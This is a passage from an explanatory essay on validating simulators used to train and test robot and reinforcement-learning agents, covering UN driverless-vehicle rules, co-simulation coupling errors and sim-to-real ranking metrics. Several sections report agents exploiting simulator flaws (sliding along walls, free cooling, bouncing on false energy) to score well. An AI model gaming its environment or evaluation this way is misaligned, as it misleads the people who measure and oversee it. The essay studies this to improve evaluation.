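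Vehicle law now uses this approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that their vehicles drive at least as safely as a competent human. They present the evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

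Virtual results count only if the manufacturer can show that they are credible. In the words of UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, gives the details from the draft of January 2026. For each simulation toolchain, meaning the set of programs behind a test result, manufacturers must:

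- state what it applies to, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- document estimates of its numerical error
- review the results of its validation tests and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so gains from strict rules about them, but other documents support the main point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record from a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a 10 June proposal to add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. In another GlobalAutoRegs record, the European Commission says assessors may run their own confirmatory tests virtually, and that it expects those tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. This expectation is close to NASA's rule about staying within the tested range.

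The draft does not set a required level of accuracy. London reports that the quality of a simulation must be proportionate to the risk, and suggests that regulators avoided a fixed threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure the software. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release. Monitoring may matter most for errors like the delivery robot's, because it would reveal the real bump rate even if nobody had questioned the simulated one.

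The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties, and neither version automatically binds carmakers everywhere. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries that signed the 1998 treaty, including the United States, are expected to begin bringing the text into their own law. The version under the 1958 treaty is UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December.

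Regulators were already discussing a second phase in October. The documents GlobalAutoRegs lists include one from Japan about cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a model decides. An assessor would have to infer such a car's priorities from its driving, much of which would be simulated. The UN rules address whether the car drives safely but don't cover that inference.

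### Assessing the delivery robot

To apply the method, the hospital's safety team first has to write down what it wants to know. "The weight the robot gives a bump" could mean the penalty in its training reward or the tradeoff it will make between time and bumps in the real hospital. The flawed simulator recovers the penalty exactly but gets the tradeoff badly wrong so, as the engineers argue, the same code and test are valid for one use and invalid for the other.

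Suppose the team wants to know about the real hospital. It finds that the robot will spend up to $k$ extra minutes to avoid one busy corridor, which implies a bump price of $k/p$. (The threshold of $3/p$ from the choice between two routes behaves in the same way.) The price inferred with the simulated bump rate compares with the price inferred with the real one as follows:

$$\frac{c_{\text{sim}}}{c_{\text{real}}} = \frac{k/p_{\text{sim}}}{k/p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{sim}}}.$$

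A small percentage error in the bump rate therefore produces about the same percentage error in the price, in the opposite direction. If the simulated rate is 10% too low, the price comes out 11% too high. If the simulated rate is 0.05 and the real one is 0.30, the price comes out at six times the correct price.

The acceptance limit follows from the decision. Suppose the team would not retrain the robot over a discrepancy of less than 25%, so it can tolerate an error of up to 25% in the inferred weight on bumps. Under the formula, the real bump rate must then be within 25% of the simulated one. For a simulated rate of 0.05, the real rate must be between 0.0375 and 0.0625, and the hospital's 0.30 is far outside that range. A team that only wanted to know whether the robot gave bumps any weight at all could accept a much larger error, perhaps even a sixfold one.

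A sensitivity analysis shows that the simulated travel times also need checking. The 3 in $3/p$ is the difference in minutes between the 5-minute route and the 2-minute route. If the simulated long route takes half a minute too long, an error of only 10%, the difference grows to 3.5 minutes and the inferred price rises by 17%. That leaves room for only about 7% error in the bump rate if both errors push the price up. The delivery reward doesn't need to be validated because it doesn't affect the choice of route.

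To test the bump rate, engineers would send the robot down the busy corridor repeatedly and count the trips that end in a bump. Suppose they have corrected the simulated rate to 0.30 and want to confirm that the real rate lies between 0.225 and 0.375. If 30% of trips end in a bump, about 145 trips are enough for a standard 95% confidence interval to fit inside those limits. If 27% do, they need about 375 trips, because 27% is closer to the lower limit. Both estimates are valid only if the trips are independent, which they wouldn't be if the engineers ran them all during one crowded shift change.

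The team should also require the whole interval to fit. NASA's minimum is lower. It requires the uncertainty ranges for the simulated and real results to overlap, and lets projects define what counts as good agreement. With little data, the ranges overlap too easily. If the real rate is 0.30, ten trips have a 38% chance of producing two bumps or fewer. The 95% interval for any such count includes the flawed simulator's rate of 0.05, so the simulator would pass the overlap check more than a third of the time.

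One practical problem is that 145 trips at a rate of 0.30 means bumping into people about 44 times. A hospital would probably use volunteers in a mock corridor, and then the evidence could reach only level 3. Rarer harms require more trips for the same precision, about 1,200 at a real rate of 0.05 and about 6 million for an injury that happens once in 100,000 trips. The method therefore requires the most real data for rare harms, which are also the cases where people most want to use a simulator instead.

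### Inputs that nobody validated

An engineer who simulates a wing can choose speeds and angles that a wind tunnel has covered, but one who trains an agent doesn't choose the inputs this way. Training reinforces any behavior that scores well, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong, so it can lead the agent into conditions that nobody tested. This happened with the box-surfing agents and with Singh's walking policies, which strayed far from the recorded data.

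This is the most serious objection to relying on a validated range, and the definition of that range makes it worse. NASA defines the domain of validation as the region that encloses all the test points, but that region can contain large untested gaps. Suppose engineers test the robot at high speed in empty corridors and at low speed in crowded ones. If they describe the result as a range of speeds and a range of crowd levels, high speed in a dense crowd falls inside both, though nobody has tested it. A robot trained among simulated nurses who always dodge in time would have no reason to slow down in a crowd.

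Defenders of the standard can reply that validation was always meant to be repeated. NASA has engineers begin each new application with a fresh use assessment. If that rule were extended to treat each newly trained policy as a new application, engineers should record the states the policy visits, compare them with the tested range, and collect real data for any states outside that range. They would then correct the simulator, retrain the agent and check again, because the new policy may exploit a different weakness in the simulator. They could stop once a policy stayed within conditions where the simulator had proved accurate.

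The reply is sound, but the process may not end soon, and each round requires more real data. Engineers could try to shorten it by penalising the agent for leaving the tested range, but the penalty would change the tradeoffs that a test of values is supposed to measure. A similar penalty led one of Singh's simulated robots to end each episode almost at once.

An inference about an agent's values depends on the options it turned down as well as the states it visited. Some researchers argue that only errors the agent meets matter, and checking the states it visits may be enough to predict its performance. But if a robot always takes the long route and never enters the busy corridor, that check would miss an error in the corridor's simulated bump rate. An observer needs that rate to infer how much extra travel the robot would accept to avoid a bump. To measure it, engineers would have to send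 the robot down the corridor, perhaps under manual control, and count the bumps.

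## Errors that arise when simulators are coupled

Engineers often assemble a large simulator from smaller ones. A hospital preparing for a delivery robot might get a motor model from the manufacturer, a lift model from a building firm and a crowd model from a university. In co-simulation, these programs run separately and exchange data at set times, so each supplier can use its own tools and keep its equations secret. *Co-simulation* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2017) lists applications in cars, power grids, building services, ships and robots.

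Programs that have each been validated for their intended use can still give wrong answers when combined. Engineers who test a program alone can give it exact inputs, but in a co-simulation its inputs come from the other programs and are out of date between exchanges. Gomes and colleagues trace most of the field's difficulties to the question of whether a property that every part has, such as accuracy, carries over to the whole. Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2017) warn in *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations* that mixing different methods of calculation can make the whole less accurate than its least accurate part.

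### One step of a co-simulation

A simulation unit is a model together with the solver that calculates its behaviour. A coordinating algorithm, the orchestrator, moves data between the units and controls how far each one advances. The interval between exchanges is the macro time step, $H$. One step usually goes like this:

1. At time $t$, the orchestrator reads every unit's outputs and copies them to the units that need them as inputs.
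2. It tells every unit to advance to time $t + H$.
3. Each unit calculates alone, often in many smaller internal steps. It needs input values for the whole interval but has only those from time $t$ and earlier, so it has to guess the rest. The simplest guess is that the input stays constant. A unit can also extrapolate, for example by continuing the recent trend in a straight line.
4. When all the units reach $t + H$, the orchestrator reads their new outputs and the cycle repeats.

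The units can also run in turn, so that later ones use the finished results of earlier ones. This tends to be more accurate, but the units can no longer run in parallel. Repeating each step until inputs and outputs agree is usually more accurate still, but it requires the units to return to an earlier state, which many commercial programs can't do.

Most engineers don't have to write the connections from scratch. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines a standard package, a ZIP file containing a model's code and a description of its variables. A package made for co-simulation also includes any solver the model needs. More than 280 tools support the standard, according to the project's page, *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*. But a shared format doesn't make the results accurate. The first version, the MODELISAR consortium's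 *Functional Mock-up Interface for Co-Simulation*, doesn't specify the coordinating algorithm, so whoever connects the units has to choose $H$.

A poorly chosen coupling can cause very large errors even when each simulator is accurate. Gomes and colleagues analyse two masses joined by a spring and a damper. Each side has its own perfectly accurate simulator, and the two exchange data every 0.001 seconds. With a weak damper, the simulated motion dies away as it should. With an extremely strong one, the simulated values eventually grow about 76-fold at every exchange. Smaller errors are a greater risk when training an agent because, unlike this obvious failure, they leave the simulation looking normal.

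### How a delay creates energy

Suppose one unit models a motor and another models a cart that it pushes. During one step the force starts at $F_0$ and grows at a steady rate $F'$. The cart moves at a constant velocity $v$ because other forces balance the push. Power is force times velocity, so the motor unit gives out

$$\int_0^H (F_0 + F's)\,v\,ds = F_0vH + \tfrac{1}{2}F'vH^2.$$

The cart unit holds the force at $F_0$ for the whole step and receives only $F_0vH$. The mismatch is

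$$\Delta E = \tfrac{1}{2}F'vH^2.$$

If the force grows by 100 newtons per second and the cart moves at 2 metres per second, each 0.1-second step loses 1 joule. At ten steps a second, the loss is 10 watts. Each 0.01-second step loses 0.01 joules, a hundred times less, but there are ten times as many steps, so the loss is 1 watt. Shortening the step tenfold therefore reduces the error per second only tenfold.

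If the force falls instead, the cart receives energy that the motor never supplied. The gains and losses cancel if the force rises and then returns to its old value at the same velocity.

With a spring, the errors don't cancel, because both add energy. As a body moves away from its resting point, the spring pulls back harder, but the body's unit is still using the earlier, weaker pull, so the body loses less energy than it should. On the way back, the pull weakens while the unit uses the earlier, stronger one, so the body gains more energy than it should. For a spring of stiffness $k$, the force changes at a rate $kv$, and the formula gives false power of about $kv^2H/2$ when steps are short. A damper removes power in proportion to $v^2$, so the delay acts as negative damping.

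Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations*, measured false energy in a model of one wheel of a car and the part of the chassis above it. The system started with 750 joules. When the wheel and chassis units exchanged data every millisecond, the coupling added 6.4 joules over the run. Moving the suspension from the wheel's unit to the chassis's unit raised this to about 23 joules, with the same car and step size. The second arrangement also became unstable at steps of about 11 milliseconds, compared with 58 for the first.

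### Checking the coupling

The simplest check is to repeat the run with a smaller step. For the cart, reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds reduces the loss from 10 watts to 5. The 5-watt difference between the runs equals the error remaining in the second, so an engineer can use it to estimate the correct answer. Gomes and colleagues describe a version that can be used during a run, by comparing one long step with two short ones from the same starting point. This version requires units that can go back and repeat a step.

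Simulations with smaller steps take longer to run, and very small steps add rounding errors. Some couplings don't reliably become more accurate as the step shrinks. Even when they do, the results approach the exact behaviour of the combined models, which may differ from real behaviour. For example, if simulated nurses move aside too promptly because of how they are modelled, a smaller step won't correct this.

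Engineers can also check whether energy balances at each connection. This works if the units exchange a pair of quantities whose product is power, such as force and velocity or voltage and current. Each unit calculates the power crossing the connection by multiplying the value it sends by the value it received. The two results should match, and any difference is an energy residual. Sadjina and colleagues based their ECCO method on this idea. It needs only the exchanged data, so it works with units whose contents are secret and never has to repeat a step.

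ECCO estimates the false energy by multiplying the mismatch in power at the end of a step by the length of the step. For the cart this gives $F'vH^2$, twice the true figure, because the mismatch starts at zero and is largest at the end. The overestimate hardly matters for choosing a step size, but anyone who used it to correct an agent's recorded energy use would make twice the correction needed.

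The method then shortens the step when the residual is too large and lengthens it when the residual is small enough to allow it. In the car model, adaptive steps averaging 1 millisecond cut the false energy from 6.4 joules to 1.6, and in the worse arrangement from 23 joules to 1.6. Sadjina and Pedersen (2016), in *Energy Conservation and Coupling Error Reduction in Non-Iterative Co-Simulations*, also corrected each input using the mismatch from the previous step. The combination reduced coupling errors by up to 98%.

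An energy check can't detect every delay. Sadjina and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that most existing models didn't exchange suitable pairs, and some couplings involve no energy at all. For example, a crowd model might send the delivery robot only the nurses' positions. If it sends them every 0.2 seconds, a nurse walking at 1.5 metres per second can be 30 centimetres from where the robot's unit has placed her. That error could change the simulated bump rate without adding any energy for the check to detect.

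Similar delays can occur within a single simulator. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) checks simulators against physical rules that should always hold, such as conservation of energy or the fixed length of a rigid arm. With noise-free data, the method identified the broken rule for all fifteen deliberately planted faults. The paper also compares successive releases of eleven training environments. It finds no evidence that the physics changed, but it does find that Reacher, a robot-arm task, gave agents an out-of-date reading of the arm's position.

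### Errors from changing the step

*Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (Kyllingstad, December 2025) showed that adaptive steps can themselves introduce an error. The error arises when two simulation units each keep a running total of the same flow. For example, the units for a weight and for the spring it hangs on may both work out how far the spring has stretched by adding up the velocity over time. The weight's unit calculates how the velocity changes during each step, while the spring's unit holds it constant.

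If the velocity changes by $\Delta q$ during a step, the two totals move apart by $H\Delta q/2$. With a constant step, these gaps add up to $H/2$ times the overall change in velocity. For a weight that starts and ends at rest the overall change is zero, so the totals agree again at the end. If the step changes from $H_1$ to $H_2$ partway through, the earlier gaps no longer cancel the later ones. That leaves a discrepancy of

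$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(H_2 - H_1),$$

where $q$ is the velocity at the moment of the change. The error depends on the difference between the steps, so even a change to a smaller step can cause it.

In Kyllingstad's example, a weight on a damped spring starts at rest, one unit from its equilibrium point. The adaptive run's step begins at 0.1 and soon drops to about a tenth of that, when the velocity is about −0.2. The formula gives a permanent disagreement of about 0.01, or 1% of the initial stretch. (Kyllingstad's text has 0.1, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The run with a fixed step of 0.1 ends with almost no disagreement, although its steps are never shorter than the adaptive run's. When the weight starts with a velocity of 1, the adaptive run does better.

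A second example has two tanks joined by a pipe. Each unit tracks the volume in its own tank, and when the step size changes, the total drifts further from the amount of fluid put in. Kyllingstad suggests limiting how sharply the step size can change, and starting with the smallest step when a simulation begins with fast movement. The analysis covers only inputs held constant and units running in parallel. Better extrapolation would probably reduce the error.

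Kyllingstad, who had helped develop ECCO, used its error estimate to control the step size in the spring example. So a method that improves the energy balance can still leave two units with different positions for the same object. If a trained agent's sudden movements change the step size, its behaviour partly determines the error, and training could reinforce movements that produce errors in the agent's favour.

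### An agent that pays for energy

False energy can make the penalty for an action too small, much as racing simulators let agents reverse their steering without penalty. An invented robot with springy legs illustrates the effect on apparent values. Its designers penalize it 1 point per second and 10 points per kilojoule. On one trip, it can walk smoothly, which takes 120 seconds and 9 kilojoules, or bounce, which takes 100 seconds and 15 kilojoules. The total penalty is 210 points for walking and 250 for bouncing, so the robot should walk.

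Suppose the legs and the body are separate units that exchange data every 0.01 seconds. The legs have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and when the robot bounces, the square of the velocity averages 1 m²/s². The reverse-damper formula gives 50 watts of false power, or 5 kilojoules over the trip. The motors supply that much less energy, so bouncing loses only 200 points in the simulator. If walking barely moves the springs, it still loses 210 points, and the robot learns to bounce.

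On real ground, an observer sees the robot use 6 extra kilojoules to save 20 seconds. That makes sense only if the robot values a kilojoule at less than 3.3 points, a third of the penalty the designers set, so it seems wasteful. In the simulator, an observer sees it use 1 extra kilojoule to save the same 20 seconds, which is consistent with any penalty below 20 points per kilojoule, including the correct one.

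| Time between exchanges | False energy from bouncing | Extra energy bouncing seems to need | Energy prices at which the robot learns to bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling error | 0 kJ | 6 kJ | Below 3.3 points per kJ |
| 0.01 s | 5 kJ | 1 kJ | Below 20 points per kJ |
| 0.02 s | 10 kJ | −4 kJ | Any price |

When the coupled simulators exchange data every 0.02 seconds, bouncing seems to save energy. Designers who saw the real robot wasting power would probably increase the penalty for energy use and retrain the robot in the same simulation. That would strengthen its preference for bouncing.

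A coupling that loses energy can make a robot seem to care more about saving energy than its designers intended. Suppose they subtract 2.5 points per kilojoule used, and bouncing takes 6 kilojoules more than walking on real ground but saves 20 points elsewhere. Bouncing is worthwhile there, since the extra energy loses the robot only 15 points. If the simulator loses another 5 kilojoules whenever the robot bounces, the penalty rises to 27.5 points and the robot learns to walk. An observer who saw it walk on real ground would infer an energy penalty above 3.3 points per kilojoule.

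An agent that can vary its force between exchanges could also exploit the delay by pushing hard just before each exchange and easing off immediately afterwards. The body's simulator would apply the hard push for the whole step, while the motor would use energy for only a small part of it. On a real robot, this would look like pointless twitching.

### Learned controllers and time steps

Researchers have found that delays and step sizes affect learned controllers, but the studies described here concern performance. None of them traces an agent's apparent priorities to false energy from a coupling, so this link is an inference.

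The closest case comes from building control. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained agents to run the cooling of a simulated office building in Brisbane. The agents chose settings once an hour, and the co-simulation package exchanged data every ten minutes. When an input changed at an exchange, some rules inside the package kept using old values. In one instance the chillers stayed off, and the standing water heated beyond the fluid model's valid range. Someone who saw only the temperatures might have concluded that the controller valued saving electricity over cooling the building. The researchers fixed the problem by moving on-off decisions outside the package.

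The paper also reports that the agents quickly found and exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling in the model. It doesn't attribute the free cooling to coupling, but the finding supports one part of the inference, that an agent charged for energy will find energy it isn't charged for. Reporting how much cooling each controller failed to deliver exposed these errors immediately.

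The building results also show that a small simulator error can confuse a comparison between controllers. In one task, the agent used 0.18% less energy than the best simple rule, but the packaged model and a continuous simulation of the same equations differed by 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on the ranking of controllers whose results are this close, and the same caution applies to calling one of them thriftier with energy.

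A delay inside one simulator made a controller for a 270-gram four-legged robot fail. According to *Around the World* (2026), the simulator held each motor command constant over several rounds of calculation, which disturbed the contact forces on lower legs weighing about a gram. The researchers replayed the same behaviour in other simulators and caught the problem before using the real robot.

A robot can also seem wasteful because its simulator leaves out some of the energy the robot uses. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy that researchers first trained in simulation, where power use is hard to model, and then tuned on measurements from the real robot. Tuning cut the power drawn from the battery by 24–28% while the robot still walked well, so the untuned policy had been wasting power. The cause was poor modelling of power use rather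 than coupling, but the robot would have seemed indifferent to energy in the same way.

The time step can also limit what an agent is able to do. In *ModelicaGym* (2019), an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart by controlling a packaged model. With a step of 1 second, the pole could fall before the agent had another chance to act, so we cannot infer from a dropped pole how much the agent was rewarded for keeping it up.

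Changing the step size can alter how much an agent appears to value future rewards. Training usually discounts rewards once per step, so smaller steps discount the same period more heavily, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning* (2024) points out. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.5 seconds, a reward 10 seconds away keeps 82% of its value. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it keeps only 13%, and the agent will seem far more impatient, though nobody intended this. Engineers can prevent the change by raising the discount factor to about 0.999 when they shorten the step.

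## The predictivity view that simulated rankings must hold in reality

Every simulator has fidelity errors, and finding them all is slow. Many robotics researchers have an easier goal, which is to find the best of several agents. A simulator can be good enough for that even if all its numbers are wrong. If it adds 10 points to every robot's success rate, the best robot in simulation is still the best in reality. A team choosing between robots could rely on that simulator, even though an engineer who needed success rates accurate to 5 points would reject it.

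Predictivity is the degree to which differences between agents in simulation hold in reality. Supporters of this view care about predictivity more than realism. They developed the view for performance measures, such as success rates. Extending it to values means claiming that if one robot seems more careful than another in simulation, it will also be more careful in reality.

### Nine navigation models in one room

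Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that simulators "need not be a perfect replica of reality to be useful". They wanted to know whether the results of a 2019 navigation contest, run entirely in the Habitat simulator, would hold on a real robot.

The researchers trained nine navigation models in simulation, with different sensors and training settings. Each model had to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in an unfamiliar room and stop within 20 centimetres of it. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a real room in three layouts (easy, medium and hard) and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Every model attempted five routes three times in each layout, which makes 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

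The researchers measured the success rate and also path efficiency. A failed run scores 0 for path efficiency, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest possible path and $p$ is the distance the robot travelled. For each measure, they plotted the nine models' real scores against their simulated scores and calculated the correlation, which they called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. A value near 1 means that models which do better in simulation also do better in reality, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores say almost nothing about the real ones.

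With the contest's settings, the coefficient was 0.603 for path efficiency but only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely differed, although their real success rates varied widely.

Both figures come from the same simulator and the same runs, so predictivity has to be judged separately for each measure. A team that has shown its simulator is predictive for success can't assume it is also predictive for collisions.

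### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, a behavior many video games use to make the controls feel smooth. The real robot has bump sensors and stops on contact. Some agents had learned to press into walls and slide around obstacles. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall, so the measured path could be shorter than the shortest possible one.

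The simulated robot lost no reward for driving into walls, just as the racing car lost none for its steering reversals. A real robot that keeps driving into walls after this training seems not to care about damage.

The researchers then looked for the settings that gave the highest correlation, trying sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error. The contest had also used no movement error, so turning off sliding accounts for the whole improvement. The coefficient rose from 0.603 to 0.875 for path efficiency and from 0.18 to 0.844 for success. For path efficiency, the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five, out of 36.

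The result for movement error favours the predictivity view. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, yet the simulator predicted real performance best when its simulated robot moved exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the errors they modelled didn't match the real ones. Adding a feature that sounds realistic can therefore make a simulator less useful.

The improved figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and room they used to report the gain. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since it came from one switch with a clear physical rationale. But nine models is a small sample, and the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844 and −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18. The coefficient was also fragile, falling by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned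 surfaces.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but their own results are milder. The three models trained with sliding had an average real path efficiency of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. Those three also trained without movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. In a larger set of simulated buildings, turning off sliding cut the average from 0.61 to 0.34 for the models trained with it and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the others. The models trained with sliding did depend on it more, but the small test room may not have exposed this.

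Sliding still distorts results. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) covers agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. On one common benchmark, allowing sliding raised their success rates by 12 to 36 points. Only three of the published papers surveyed state whether they allowed it. Turning sliding off lowered the rate of successes that involved a collision for all but one agent, which made most agents look more careful. But it also made every agent look more careless on another measure, the share of steps with a collision, which rose from 4–8% to 14–62% as agents got stuck against walls.

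### Three ways to score a ranking

The coefficient that Kadian and colleagues used is the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one.

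Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies. With $n$ policies, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between policy $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and take the largest real gap among them. They then average over all the policies:

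$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \, |y_i - y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 50%, 52% and 80%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the rank correlation is 0.5 and the MMRV is 0.013. If it swaps the last two, the rank correlation is again 0.5, but the MMRV is 0.187. The second mistake matters far more, because a team could choose a policy whose success rate is 28 percentage points below that of the best one.

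Researchers often pool results from several tasks before calculating a correlation. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, uses 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling can mislead, because a simulator that captures only which tasks are hard can get a high correlation without distinguishing between any two policies. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) compares this to an 1884 trial of tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct, when always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

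### Robot evaluation in 2026

Most recent studies test policies that control a robot arm using camera images and, usually, a written instruction. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds a physics simulator from a video of the scene. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs a real workspace from video. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a physics engine to generate video of what would happen after each action, and a second AI model scores the result. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, of which REALM did best and SIMPLER did worst.

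| Study | Policies | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 on four tasks, 3 on three others | 0.911 | – | 0.018 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.989 | 0.970 | – |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 | – | 0 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, REALM | 5 | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| The same study, SIMPLER | 5 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

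Most of these figures are high, but they come from very few policies. With three policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The results also depend on the test conditions. The third simulator in the comparison, VLA-Arena, had a rank correlation of 1 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed things like the lighting. They ran only five real trials for each policy, task and type of change, so chance may explain part of that difference.

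The test procedure also affects how well simulated results correlate with real ones. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong correlations for its own simulator. It also finds that policies scoring 90–95% in an older simulator, Libero, ranged from poor to good in reality, much like the success rates in Habitat. But when Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS, its average correlation was more than 0.59 below that of their own simulator. They ran the policies without extra training, whereas PolaRiS does better when policies are first trained briefly on its simulated data. Similar training raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Such training is awkward for a test of values, because it might change the priorities the test is meant to reveal.

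Defenders of the view accept that simulated scores are biased. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* that policies scored slightly higher in their learned simulator than in reality on three of four tasks. They argue that the simulator is still useful, because a policy that does much better than another in simulation will probably do better in reality too.

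This works best when the bias is similar for every policy, and it may not be. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that simulation overstated success rates by 9 points for one policy and 31 for another. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was lighter and easier to knock away. Comparisons between the policies still held, but a bias that varies by 22 points could reverse the order of two policies whose real scores differ by less.

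### What a high correlation guarantees

Viola calculated how much success a team could lose by using a simulator to choose the best policy for each task. None of the 51 correlations in eleven robot papers guarantees a choice within 5 points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, is compatible with a loss of 14.4 points. Correlation depends on squared errors, so modest mistakes hardly lower it. A team that chooses a policy 0.1 worse than the best loses the full 0.1, even though the mistake may add only about 0.01 in squared error.

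The MMRV gives a tighter limit. With $K$ policies and a single top scorer on each task, the average loss is at most $K/2$ times the MMRV. For Ranawaka and colleagues' simulator, with at most five policies and an MMRV of 0.018, the limit is 4.5 points.

These limits are worst cases, and actual losses are often smaller. Choosing by SIMPLER's scores would have lost 1.7 points per task in one comparison with real trials and 41.5 points per task in another.

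Like a domain of validation, a guarantee of this kind covers only what the researchers tested. Viola shows that a study must include at least 19 policies before a 95% guarantee about one new policy can be relied on to rule anything out. None of the eleven robot papers included more than eight. The calculation also assumes that the new policy is like the old ones. That is doubtful if engineers have trained it further in the same simulator, because it has had more opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

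### When safety ranks the other way

A simulator can rank policies perfectly on success and get their safety backwards. Suppose a hospital compares three delivery robots:

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 60% | 75% | 90% | |
| Success in reality | 50% | 65% | 80% | 1 |
| Bumps per trip in simulation | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | |
| Bumps per trip in reality | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 |

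This could happen if robot C completes more deliveries by pushing through crowds when robot A would give up and turn back. The simulated nurses step aside too quickly, so pushing through is almost harmless in simulation and gets the robot away from people sooner.

In simulation, robot C looks like the most effective and most careful robot. In reality, choosing it over robot A means about 1.3 extra bumps for every extra delivery. If a delivery earns 10 points and a bump loses 20, as in the earlier example, and travel time is ignored, the robots average 4.8, 6.5 and 8.2 points per trip in simulation but 3, 0.5 and −2 in reality. The ranking by points is reversed in the hospital, even though simulated and real success are perfectly correlated.

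In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on household tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, and used automatic monitors to detect safety violations such as dropping or spilling something. They compared 12 matched pairs of results, with 30 trials for each figure. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

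The correlation of 0.09 for violations is uncertain. With 12 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.63, and a violation rate of 20% measured over 30 trials has a standard error of about 7 points. The success rates come from the same trials, but they may differ more between policies, which would make a correlation easier to detect. The true correlation for violations may therefore be higher than 0.09, but the high correlation for success is not evidence that it is.

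Peng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 for "safe success", the share of trials in which the robot completed the task without a violation. This figure may be high mainly because the measure includes success, so despite the name, it may not show that the simulator predicts safety well. A team that reported only safe success would have missed the problem with violations.

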